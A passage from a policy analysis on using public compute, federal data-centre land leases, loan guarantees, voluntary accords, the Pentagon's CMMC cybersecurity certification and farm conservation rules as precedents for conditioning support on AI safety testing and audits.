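Conditions could reach smaller companies that want to compete with the leaders. The British start-up scheme received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours in its first three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is more than Isambard-AI could supply in 16 months. Some applicants were building what the fund calls "frontier AI models". When applicants want far more computing time than is available, the government can ask for safety tests and still allocate all of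 it.

Operators also have good remedies while a project is running. The University of Bristol can suspend access if the university or UKRI thinks a user is breaking the terms, and it can close the account for a material breach. Once the developer has trained its model and taken it away, the university can sue for any loss, but the main terms do not let it recover the value of the computing hours. Conditions on how a company releases its model would therefore need a separate penalty. A simpler option is to withhold the last part of an award until the model has passed its tests.

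### Would the rules burden the wrong people?

One objection is that these conditions would burden academics while leaving the largest developers untouched. A safety audit might cost $100,000, but a Gateway award is worth $20,000 at $2 per hour of computing time, so researchers would likely turn down an award that required them to pay for an audit. Universities also have fewer lawyers and compliance staff than large companies, and many academic projects, such as a model that sorts medical images, pose little risk of a major disaster.

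GovAI's tiers would limit much of this burden. A Gateway user would sign a code of conduct and face an occasional spot check, while the $100,000 audit would cost less than 4 percent of the value of a 1.4-million-hour award. Even for awards that large, the operator could exempt projects that clearly cannot produce a dangerous general-purpose model. It could also cover the cost of the audit with extra computing time or provide its own testers.

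Tiered requirements do not constrain the largest developers, which have their own data centres. GovAI hoped that the NAIRR would set standards that others might follow, and public programmes could at least show which tests are practical and train people to run them, but these companies can ignore the example. To bind them, a government would need to regulate them or attach conditions to something they want more than computing time, such as leases of federal land for data centres.

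Public compute can also support outsiders who test the largest developers' models. Heim and Anderljung estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 probably needed less than $100 of computing. They recommended letting researchers spend their public allocations on models that companies host, and the NAIRR already offers access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies still choose what access to give, and the more revealing tests may require more access than ordinary customers get.

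## Federal land and finance for AI data centres

The largest AI developers have little use for public computing time, but they need land and electricity for their own data centres. Executive Order 14141, which Joe Biden signed on 14 January 2025, offered sites on federal land and required the companies running data centres there to cooperate with government tests of AI models. Donald Trump revoked it six months later, apparently before any company had signed a lease. The Energy Department has since leased or offered land at five sites, on terms that mostly cover money, electricity and foreign ownership.

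### The safety duties in Biden's order

The order directed the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each for "frontier" data centres, meaning those that could produce models roughly as good as the best of their time. Companies would compete for the sites, and the winners would aim to run them at full capacity by the end of 2027. Applicants had to describe their plans for AI training and site security.

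The text, the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), listed ten kinds of lease terms. Four of them gave the government some oversight of the companies or their models:

- Companies had to follow standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security that protected model weights as well as buildings and equipment. NIST and its AI Safety Institute would help choose the standards.
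- Owners and operators had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of models' national security risks and other significant risks.
- Companies had to report who was financing the site and the models running there. They also had to limit the role of any investor the departments objected to on national security grounds.
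- Companies had to work with the government on recurring assessments of what models developed at the site meant for national security, and offer it those models on terms no worse than market rates.

Other terms covered construction dates, American-made chips and spare computing for start-ups. Companies also had to pay fair market rent and buy enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour.

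The memorandum's evaluation duty extended to any model run or stored at a federal site, including models trained elsewhere. For example, it would have covered a model that a developer trained in its own data centre in Texas and then ran for customers from a federal site.

The order was much less clear about what the duty required. It set no pass mark, gave the institute no power to delay a release, and specified no penalty for a company that signed the memorandum and then cooperated as little as possible. It backed hardware security more firmly, giving the Defense Department a year to issue regulations with penalties and telling the Energy Department to impose much the same rules on its own sites.

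The order also placed the evaluation duty on whoever owned or operated the data centre. If that company rented space to an AI developer, the developer might have escaped the duty unless the lease included a clause passing it on.

### What replaced it

Trump's Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), revoked Biden's order but still directs agencies to make federal land available for data centres. It also tells the Commerce Department to launch a financial support initiative, which could include loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. A project can qualify by adding more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or by committing at least $500 million of capital spending. The order contains no requirement to test models or protect their weights.

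The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the revocation by citing "pages of DEI and climate requirements". Trump could have removed the demanding clean power terms and kept the duties on security and evaluation.

Only an executive order imposed those duties, and no company had yet spent money complying with them, so none had a commercial reason to defend them.

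The new order also makes it easier to fund data centres without an environmental review. It presumes that federal aid below half of a project's cost does not give an agency substantial control over it, so a $10 billion data centre could receive $4.9 billion of federal loans without the review that major federal actions normally need. But an agency lending that much could ask for a great deal of control before releasing the money.

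### Which sites the government has offered

The U.S. Department of Energy identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and picked four of them in July, according to *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*. A fifth project is going ahead at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio.

| Site | Developer | Planned size or land on offer | Status |
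|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, part of SoftBank | 10 gigawatts | Leasing land; broke ground in March 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra supplying power | 1.8 gigawatts | Companies selected; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Selected in July 2026 to negotiate a phased lease |
| Idaho National Laboratory | None announced | Up to 100,000 acres | Applications closed in November 2025 |
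| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None announced | About 245 acres | Proposals closed in December 2025 |

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) provides the details for Portsmouth, and the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) provides those for Paducah. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) stresses that Amentum does not yet have a final lease.

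The Idaho terms resemble those of an ordinary commercial lease. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Energy Department offers no funding, wants rent mainly in cash and expects at least ten years of operation. The 100,000-acre figure comes from Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. The department expected to choose a developer for Idaho by December 2025, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have announced one there or at Oak Ridge.

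None of the three companies chosen to develop the data centres is a leading AI developer. Brookfield is an investment firm, SB Energy builds power projects and Amentum is an engineering contractor. They will presumably rent much of their capacity to AI companies. A duty to test models would therefore have to apply to the tenants, which Biden's order did not clearly ensure.

The announcements give details about electricity but contain no promise to test models. At Paducah, NextEra plans more generation and storage than the campus needs, so that the surplus can help lower local bills. SB Energy has committed to build 10 gigawatts of generation at Portsmouth and to help fund the site's environmental clean-up.

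Politics probably explains much of this emphasis. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that data centres have provoked grassroots opposition from both parties. People near a site notice their electricity bills, but few have reason to ask how the tenant evaluates its models.

### The published terms for Oak Ridge

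The most detailed public terms are in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which covers two areas at Oak Ridge. The department treats the deal as a property transaction, so neither the Federal Acquisition Regulation nor the AI clauses that agencies put in purchase contracts apply.

| Subject | Biden's order | Oak Ridge request |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Evaluations with the AI Safety Institute | No apparent duty |
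| Security | Federal standards that protect model weights | A plan tailored to the site, based on existing standards |
| Investors | Report funding and limit investors the departments reject | Majority US ownership and control, and notice of many foreign ties |
| Electricity | New clean power, matched hour by hour | New generation, with nuclear and geothermal encouraged |
| Rent | Fair market value | Proposed by the applicant and negotiated |
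| Government use | Access to models at market rates or better | Computing or data services, if the applicant offers them |

The foreign ownership terms are stricter than in Biden's order. A company must warn the department before borrowing from a lender in a country of concern or licensing related technology there, and must report any change to its board. The department monitors these ties throughout the lease, which it can end if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. The company cannot appeal the department's review decision. The department is therefore willing to impose intrusive, long-lasting duties on its tenants when it considers a risk important enough.

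The security plan must address cyber, physical and supply-chain risks, and the department can require changes to it later. The request does not specify protection for model weights, though a good plan could include it. The security plan has little weight in choosing a winner because it is one of 17 elements in the "project plan", which is tied for the lowest ranking among the five selection factors. The department gives the most weight to its own financial return and the applicant's ability to pay.

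Officials may enter the property at reasonable times for any purpose consistent with the permitted use. On such a visit they could check fences, buildings and perhaps the number of chips, but they would learn almost nothing about what a model can do.

The most useful lease term for oversight may be the ordinary rule that the company needs the department's written approval to sublet, which the department can refuse for "any justifiable reason". If an AI developer wanted to rent a whole building, the department could ask it to accept outside tests of its models first. But a developer that bought cloud computing time would probably not count as a subtenant, so the department would need a separate lease term to cover it.

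### When a landlord has leverage

The land itself is worth little compared with the cost of a large data centre project. At $100,000 an acre, the 245 acres at Oak Ridge would cost about $25 million, while the Paducah project will cost more than $100 billion. Federal sites are attractive mainly because they can offer existing power lines, water and faster construction. A company that could get these elsewhere would lose little by turning down a federal site over a condition it disliked.

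Once the data centre is running, the company has far more to lose, but officials would be unlikely to evict it over a missed model test when thousands of jobs and a large power supply depended on the site.

A phased lease gives officials a smaller penalty that they might be willing to use. The first phase at Portsmouth covers 189 acres, and the Savannah River lease will also come in phases. The department could refuse to release land for the next phase until current tenants pass their tests. Amentum's lease was still under negotiation when the department announced the selection, so officials could propose such a term without amending a signed agreement.

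### Loans and guarantees

AI companies' need for capital could give the government more leverage than its land does. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* event that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance AI infrastructure. She soon clarified that OpenAI was not seeking one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed guarantees for American chip factories. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout.

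A loan guarantee can be very valuable even if the government never pays out. A guarantee that cut the interest rate on a $10 billion loan from 8 to 6 percent would save the borrower $200 million in the first year. An outside audit of the borrower's models would cost a small fraction of that, so the borrower would have good reason to accept an audit as a condition of the guarantee.

Enforcing the condition after a loan guarantee is issued would be more awkward than enforcing it on a direct loan, because declaring a default may oblige the government to pay the lender. A higher guarantee fee would be a better penalty because it would not force the company into default.

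The Energy Department runs a large loan programme that could finance the power supply for data centres. According to the Oak Ridge request, the department can lend up to 80 percent of eligible costs for up to 30 years, so a $5 billion power project might borrow $4 billion. Applicants pay for outside advisers to examine the project before the department commits to a loan, and the department monitors the project until the loan ends. The same arrangement would suit AI audits, because the borrower would pay for the experts and the government would rely on their findings.

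One obstacle is that the programme mainly finances energy, so the borrower may be a power company with no control over the models its customers run. The other is that the law restricts loans for projects that already benefit from other federal support. It exempts projects on federal land only if they pay a market rent entirely in cash.

That exception discourages some useful deals. The Oak Ridge request lets applicants offer computing time to the department's researchers as part of the rent, but doing so might cost them the chance of a loan for the same project. Giving government testers free access to a model could cause a similar problem if lawyers treated it as rent. The department could reduce the risk by writing testing into the lease as a safety duty separate from the rent.

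### Voluntary commitments

The government now seeks outside checks on leading AI developers without making them a condition of federal land or finance. In June 2026 it introduced a voluntary framework for testing models before release. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord, which Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* identifies as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

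Each company promised to adopt strong internal controls, work with an independent external auditor to assess whether they function, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the measures include protections against unintended access to systems. On paper, these commitments cover more than Biden's lease terms did, because the controls apply to the company wherever it runs its models.

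The accord's oversight is weaker because it is less independent. Biden's order would have had a government institute take part in the evaluations, whereas the accord sends the auditor's report to a committee of the company's own board, whose members have a duty to its shareholders. Trump also planned to appoint about ten people to oversee the whole effort, but press accounts of the announcement do not describe any power to demand documents or impose penalties.

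Companies that sign the accord do not appear to receive a grant, loan, contract or lease in return. Trump backed the rapid expansion of data centres on the same day, but he did not publicly make that support conditional on signing. A company that withdrew would apparently face no formal penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

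When there is nothing to recover from a company, the enforcement model predicts that it will comply only if compliance costs it nothing. Other pressures may still keep companies in the accord. The accord mentions that Congress might later turn its steps into law, and a public withdrawal would strengthen the case for that. The administration's harsh treatment of Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute may also deter companies from withdrawing. But fear of an angry president is a poor substitute for a written penalty, because his priorities can change and nobody can predict which breaches he will punish.

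The Energy Department could give the accord more force by making an annual external audit a condition of renting space at its sites. The signatories have already agreed to the audits in principle, so the extra cost should be small. The department would need to receive the reports directly and have its own right to question the auditor. Otherwise it would be giving companies cheaper or faster development in return for a promise they had already made.

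### A condition designed to limit state regulation

Governments can also use public money to discourage oversight. Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), did this with federal broadband grants to states.

Congress created the $42.45 billion broadband programme in 2021 to connect places with poor internet access. Once a state has paid for its networks, it can use some of the remaining money for other purposes. The order directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as federal law allows, make the states that have them ineligible for this remaining money. Commerce had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish its list of laws and the grant terms.

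The order also directed other agencies to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that already had a conflicting AI law could qualify without a repeal vote if it agreed not to enforce the law while it received the money.

The condition is open to legal challenge. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, because Congress had stated the condition clearly and the condition related to safe travel, one purpose of the money. The broadband law states no condition on AI regulation, and the link between rural internet cables and safety rules for AI developers is much weaker. The government could argue that differing state AI laws hold back services that depend on broadband, but that argument could justify attaching almost any technology policy to the grants.

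Even a condition that might fail in court can influence a legislature. Suppose a state expects $300 million in leftover broadband money and is considering a bill that requires AI developers to publish safety plans. Passing the bill would put the whole sum at risk until a court ruled, while the bill's benefit would be spread across the country. Legislators might reasonably wait, and developers would avoid the requirement without lobbying against it.

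## Cybersecurity requirements for US defence contractors

No AI developer appears to have been required to pass an outside safety test to get federal land, contracts or computing time. The closest precedent is the Pentagon's plan to have independent assessors check its suppliers' cybersecurity. The Pentagon spent about six years writing the rules, then suspended the outside assessments in July 2026, four months before they were due to become a general requirement.

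### The duty and the self-declarations

Many defence contractors hold controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings, which is not secret but the government must protect. In 2016 the Pentagon began requiring these contractors to meet 110 security requirements from NIST, with a deadline at the end of 2017. The requirements include multi-factor login, limits on who can open which files, activity logs and staff training.

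For years the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word that they complied with cybersecurity requirements. In 2019 its inspector general found that they did not consistently comply, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). A 2022 review of ten research contractors found all ten in violation, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. Ten firms are a small sample, and one missing control is enough for a violation, so these audits do not show how insecure the whole industry was.

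In an October 2025 survey, only 1 percent of contractors felt fully prepared for an outside audit (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*). The survey came from CyberSheath, which sells compliance services and benefits from alarming numbers. Still, the contractors had already had almost eight years to meet the standard.

### Three versions in seven years

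The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019. It added few new security duties and mainly made contractors prove that they met existing ones. Congress ordered a "consistent, comprehensive framework" for contractors' cybersecurity in the defence act for 2020, according to the Federal Register (2024), but appears to have let the Pentagon decide whether to require outside assessments.

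| Version | Main objections | What the Pentagon changed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, announced in 2019 | Complexity, number of requirements, and the price of outside assessment for small firms | Cut five levels to three, let more firms assess themselves and allowed some late fixes (November 2021) | About two years |
| Simplified version, 2021 | Cost, and whether the government would reimburse it | Issued final rules with a three-year phase-in but no promise of reimbursement (October 2024 and September 2025) | Almost four years |
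| Phased start, November 2025 | Cost to small firms and a shortage of assessors | Suspended outside assessment (July 2026) | Eight months |

Not every commenter wanted less. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, called independent audits "a fundamental necessity".

### Who has to be assessed

The level depends on the information a contract involves.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessor |
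|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 (self) | Controlled information unrelated to defence | 110 | The contractor, every three years |
| 2 (certified) | Defence-related controlled information | 110 | An accredited private firm, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information for critical programmes | 134 | Pentagon assessors, every three years |

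At every level, the contractor must also affirm each year that it still complies. For a Level 2 certificate, the contractor hires and pays the assessment firm. The firm's staff read the contractor's policies and technical records, interview its employees and test some of the controls. The Cyber AB, a non-profit working under a Pentagon contract, accredits the firms. Each firm must also pass a government inspection of its own network.

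The programme allows some failures for a limited time. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement, so the lowest possible score is −203. Under the 2024 rule, a contractor with at least 88 points can get a conditional Level 2 certificate, which lapses if the contractor does not meet the remaining requirements within 180 days. It can postpone only one-point requirements, with a partial exception for encryption, and must meet a few one-point requirements from the start.

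Since January 2025, senior acquisition officials have been able to waive the assessment for a particular purchase, but contractors must still meet the security requirements. Pentagon officials told GAO that they could use waivers if there were too few assessors. GAO objected that waivers would not fix the shortage and that frequent use could undermine the programme.

### The suspension of July 2026

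Phase one began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. Phase two, due a year later, would have required many contractors to hold a Level 2 certificate before they could win a contract. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name for itself) announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that it was suspending phase two and starting a 60-day review. It also suspended the later phases, which would have added Level 3 inspections in 2027 and covered all relevant contracts from 2028, according to Washington Technology's *DOD suspends CMMC Phase 2, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026).

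A second memo told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from open solicitations. Officers must also remove them from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change, as the law blog Byte Back (2026) explains. The 110 requirements and the self-assessments still apply.

Two memos stopped the requirement, even though it was in two final regulations, which normally take a new rulemaking to undo. The regulations have not been repealed, but Pentagon staff choose the assessment level for each contract, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, self-assessment is the only option they may now choose. A regulation can be almost as easy to reverse as a memo if it lets officials decide when to apply it.

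### Were there too few assessors?

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told reporters that more than 100,000 companies needed outside assessment and only about 100 assessors could provide it, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*.

The figure of 100 is the number of assessment firms, not their employees. The table combines figures from GAO, The Cyber AB (2026) and Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a news page from a company that sells compliance software.

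| | December 2025 | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors with Level 2 certificates | Not reported | 1,074 | About 2,000 |
| Assessment firms | 92 | 103 | More than 110 |
| Certified assessors | 633 | Not reported | More than 1,100 |

The Pentagon had earlier estimated that about 80,000 companies would need a certificate. Renewing that many every three years takes roughly 2,200 assessments a month, but the assessment firms completed only about 200 a month between March and August. If each assessment needs two people, each of the 1,100 assessors would have to take part in four a month, which is a heavy load. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the programme needed thousands of assessors.

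Phase two would have applied to new contracts as they came up, so not all 80,000 companies would have needed certificates by November 2026. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028. The shortage of assessors was a good reason to slow the phase-in, but a weaker one to stop requiring outside assessments altogether, because assessment firms have little incentive to hire when nobody has to buy a certificate.

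### How much the outside check costs

The Pentagon estimated that a small company's first outside assessment would cost about $102,000, including staff time and about $31,000 for the assessment firm. The estimate excludes the cost of the security measures because contractors should already have paid for them. The Small Business Administration puts the total at up to $594,000 with those measures included.

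CSIS, a Washington think tank, complains that some critics confuse the two costs. Figures from the Small Business Administration support the complaint. According to Secureframe, the agency put the cost with self-assessment at about $388,600, so roughly 65 percent of the expense remains after the suspension. A contractor that saves much more than the other 35 percent is probably skipping some of the security.

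Subsidising the assessments would be another way to help small firms. A pending Senate bill would offer grants of up to $100,000 each, but its $50 million budget would pay for only 500 grants of that size.

According to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026), Davies also objects that an assessment shows a company's security at only one point in time and ignores the machinery on its production lines. Both criticisms are fair. But a self-assessment also describes one point in time, and Level 2 self-assessments are as infrequent as outside ones. Continuous monitoring would address the first criticism, and the Pentagon could require it in addition to outside assessment.

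The review drew more than 1,100 responses, and Davies said over half supported the pause. By late October the review's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). There appears to have been no public date for resuming outside assessment by early December.

### Who defended the assessments

This episode is a fairly good test of the prediction that companies will defend a condition once they have paid to comply with it. By August, about 2,000 of the 80,000 contractors expected to need certificates had them, or 2.5 percent. Even if all of them wanted to keep their advantage over uncertified rivals, those rivals far outnumbered them. A phased start gives companies time to prepare, but it also means that few have paid to comply by the time a political fight over the condition begins.

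The assessment industry defended the programme. The Cyber AB told the Pentagon that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification" and asked it to preserve the value of existing certificates. It added that about 80 percent of assessment firms are small businesses that had met the same standard themselves.

Some large contractors also want proof from their suppliers, whatever the Pentagon requires. L3Harris Missile Solutions had asked suppliers for certificates by 30 July, and Elbit Systems of America warned its suppliers after the suspension that existing requirements for outside assessment might still apply. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which most respondents already had a certificate or were still working towards one. The survey came from Redspin, which has a commercial interest in certification.

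Private demand may preserve part of the system, but it can also extend the requirements to firms that don't need them. CSIS reports that large contractors often demanded Level 2 from small suppliers that held no controlled information, in case they received some later. That probably added to the complaints that led to the suspension.

Civilian agencies are taking a cheaper approach. A rule proposed in June 2026 would extend similar security duties to nearly all federal contractors, but it would rely on their own declarations rather than outside assessment.

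### Settlements for untrue declarations

With outside assessment suspended, the main deterrent against a false declaration is the False Claims Act. The Justice Department has announced a series of settlements over cybersecurity in defence contracts, including these six:

| Contractor | Year | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million |
| Penn State University | 2024 | $1.25 million |
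| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 |
| LOGZONE | 2026 | $507,144 |

Contractors' self-assessments can be far from accurate. MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of 110 in 2021. A consultant it hired put the score at −142 the following year, but the company did not correct its report until 2023, after receiving a subpoena. LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, scored −170 when Pentagon assessors inspected it.

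Whistleblowers brought the first five cases, but the LOGZONE settlement names no whistleblower and relied on the government inspection. Enforcement under self-declaration therefore depends heavily on employees who know the truth and are willing to sue. Self-assessment scores could become what Byte Back calls "Exhibit A" in such cases, because they give investigators a specific number to check.

The penalties look too small to make most companies comply. Suppose a small contractor would have to spend $388,600 on security and expects a settlement the size of LOGZONE's if caught lying about it. In the enforcement model, lying saves it money unless the combined chance of detection and enforcement exceeds 77 percent. The real threshold is probably lower, because a company could also lose its contracts and many would spend less than $388,600. But the actual chance seems far lower still, since there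 have been six settlements in about four years among tens of thousands of contractors.

### What would carry over to AI evaluations

AI developers probably judge their own models no more reliably than contractors judge their own networks. The Cyber AB admits that its self-assessment was less rigorous than the later government inspection. It blames a conflict of interest, since technical staff who report problems may look bad to their managers. The Cyber AB benefits from this argument, but it is plausible, and staff at an AI company under pressure to release a model would have a similar conflict.

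The objections about cost and capacity would be weaker for the largest AI developers. There are perhaps a dozen of them, not 80,000, so a few expert teams could test their models, and even a $1 million fee would be minor for these companies. The small-business objection would apply again if every company that resells a model needed its own test. An agency could avoid this by having each model tested once and letting resellers rely on the result.

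The biggest difference between certifying a contractor's network and certifying an AI model is that no fixed list of requirements can fully cover a model's dangerous abilities and behaviour. An assessor can check whether a network requires a second login step, and the answer stays the same until someone changes the system. An AI model that passes its tests may still have a dangerous ability the testers missed, and a new model can differ so much from the last one that the old results are of little use in judging it. A three-year certificate would not work for a product that developers replace every few months, so each major release would need a new test.

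CMMC had trouble staying current even with a fixed list of requirements. NIST revised its requirements in May 2024, but contractors still follow the previous revision, from 2020. The Pentagon planned to publish a rule in July 2026 adopting the new revision but had not done so by late August. Updating training and exams could then take up to another year.

A regulation that named particular AI tests would probably be out of date before it took effect. A better regulation would require companies to give an accredited tester access before each major release and let a technical body choose the tests, but companies would then have good reason to lobby that body for easier tests.

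Some AI safety measures suit the CMMC approach because an assessor can check them against a list. These include protecting model weights from theft, keeping logs and having a procedure for reporting incidents. It would also be reasonable to give companies 180 days to correct minor faults in record-keeping, but not to fix a model that helps users make a biological weapon. The rules would therefore need to specify which failures block a release, much as CMMC does not let contractors postpone its most important controls.

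False Claims Act cases would work against AI developers only if the developers had to make precise statements. A court can decide whether a company used multi-factor authentication, but it would struggle to decide whether a model was "safe". A contract could instead require the developer to certify which version it tested, which tests it ran, what the results were and what it has changed since.

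## Conditions on farm payments, federal patents and bank rescues

The Pentagon suspended its outside cybersecurity assessments before most contractors had to pass one, so older programmes offer better evidence of how conditions fare over decades. US farmers have had to protect erodible soil and wetlands since 1985 to keep their federal payments. Since 1980 the government has been able to license inventions it paid for to others if the owner fails to make them available. Banks rescued in 2008 and 2009 had to limit executives' pay, but many of the largest escaped the limits within about a year.

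### Soil and wetland rules for farmers

The Food Security Act of 1985 attached two conditions to most federal farm benefits, including income support, disaster aid and loans. Recipients who grow crops on highly erodible land must follow an approved conservation plan, and no recipient may drain wetlands to plant crops (the "swampbuster" rule). The whole farm can lose its benefits for a violation on one field. Farmers had until 1990 to write a plan for erodible land already under crops, and until 1995 to carry it out.

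The Department of Agriculture (USDA) first considered requiring farmers to cut erosion to a rate that would not harm the soil's long-term productivity. It dropped that standard before conservation plans were written, partly because meeting it would have made a lot of erodible land unprofitable to farm. *Have Conservation Compliance Incentives Reduced Soil Erosion?* (Claassen 2004) reports that USDA approved more than 1,600 conservation systems, but that on over half the land farmers used some mix of three fairly inexpensive practices: planting less erosive crops, leaving crop residue on the field, and tilling less.

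### How much erosion the condition prevented

Erosion on US cropland fell almost 40 percent, from 3.07 billion tons in 1982 to 1.90 billion in 1997. Claassen estimates the condition's share of this decline by subtracting the reductions it probably did not cause.

| Reduction removed | Million tons a year | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | About 1,170 |
| On land that was not highly erodible | 442 | 732 |
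| On erodible land that farmers had stopped cropping by 1997 | 365 | 367 |
| Below the rate that harms the soil | 36 | 331 |
| On farms outside the federal programmes | 36 | 295 |

The remaining 295 million tons are 25 percent of the total reduction. Even that figure may overstate the condition's effect, because some farmers would have changed their methods anyway. Machinery for reduced tillage became widely available only in the mid to late 1970s, and the practice can save fuel, labour and soil moisture. But farmers who bought the machinery for their erodible fields may also have used it on the rest of their land, and the estimate leaves out any reduction there.

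A later study, *Conservation Compliance* (Claassen, Bowman and colleagues, 2017), makes a better comparison, between similar patches of soil that were and were not subject to the soil condition. USDA applies the condition to a whole field if at least a third of it, or 50 acres, is highly erodible, so whether a patch is covered can depend on the land around it. The study adjusted for farm size, soil and other differences. Where water was the main threat, erosion fell by 39 percent (6.6 tons an acre) on land under the condition and by 24 percent (3.9 tons an acre) on land outside it. The condition therefore seems to account for about 40 percent of the reduction on the land it covered. For wind erosion, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

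The gains also lasted. The study found no significant change in erosion rates on highly erodible cropland between 1997 and 2012.

The wetland rule is harder to assess. Before 1985, farmers converted 235,000 acres of wetland a year, compared with 27,000 a year between 1992 and 1997, according to GAO's *Agricultural Conservation* (2003). GAO cautions that the effect of both conditions is difficult to measure because other factors also influence farmers.

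### Violations and waived penalties

These results are surprising given how rarely farmers lost money. Between 1993 and 2001, USDA cited 8,118 violations of the soil and wetland rules, then waived 4,948 of them (61 percent) on appeal. It gave back $40.4 million of the $59.6 million it had planned to withhold. The government kept about $2 million a year in penalties, while the benefits at stake exceeded $20 billion a year.

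Committees of farmers, elected by other farmers in the county, decide these appeals. About a third of the field offices that inspect farms told GAO that the committees did not adequately justify their waivers. Some inspectors said this gave them less reason to report violations, so the low chance of a penalty also made detection less likely.

Almost half of USDA's field offices failed to carry out some part of the rules. Over a third did not always look for drained wetlands during inspections. USDA claimed that 98 percent of inspected tracts complied, but about a fifth of its sample was land with little chance of a violation, such as permanent rangeland.

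If a farm receives $50,000 a year, has a 1 percent chance of being inspected, and would lose about a third of the money on average if caught breaking the rules, its expected penalty is roughly $160 a year. Avoiding that penalty would not justify spending much on conservation. Farmers probably complied mostly because the approved practices were cheap or even profitable, though some may have overestimated the risk. Claassen and colleagues cite research showing that farmers who think detection is unlikely are less likely to comply.

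Enforcement of the wetland rule was no stricter when auditors reviewed it again. GAO's *Farm Programs* (2021) found that inspectors checked about 1 percent of tracts a year. They identified fewer than five violators a year in North and South Dakota, which together have about 417,000 tracts. From 2010 to 2018, USDA granted 243 of the 301 waivers requested by farmers who said they had acted in good faith.

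GAO recommended inspecting the riskiest tracts instead of a random sample, and by May 2024 the inspection agency was revising its manual to do so. But the agency resisted telling its staff to report every potential violation they saw, because it doubted its legal authority and feared damaging its relationship with farmers. It also gives farmers technical advice, so it has the closeness to recipients that Mazzucato and Rodrik recommend, but not much of the independence.

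### Crop insurance leaves the condition and returns

In 1996, Congress stopped requiring farmers to protect soil and wetlands in order to receive subsidised crop insurance, so that more of them would buy it. Insurance then became a much larger part of farm support, with the government paying about 60 percent of the average premium. As a result, a growing share of federal support came without the requirement, although the conservation rules had not been repealed.

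The 2014 farm law made insurance subject to the condition again. It also ended the direct payments that farmers had received regardless of crop prices, so leaving insurance out would have weakened the condition considerably. Claassen and colleagues estimated that if insurance had been left out, farms with little to lose by violating the condition would have had 65 percent more erodible land.

Insurance subsidies also help because they rise with crop prices. When prices are high, a farmer has most to gain from ploughing a slope or draining a marsh, but also has more insurance subsidy to lose. Most other crop payments shrink when prices are high, so the potential penalty shrinks too.

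The condition on farm payments survived for 18 years without covering crop insurance subsidies, until Congress applied it to them again. But a condition is weaker when less support depends on it. The chip tax credit could similarly weaken the conditions on CHIPS Act grants.

### Court challenges to the wetland rule

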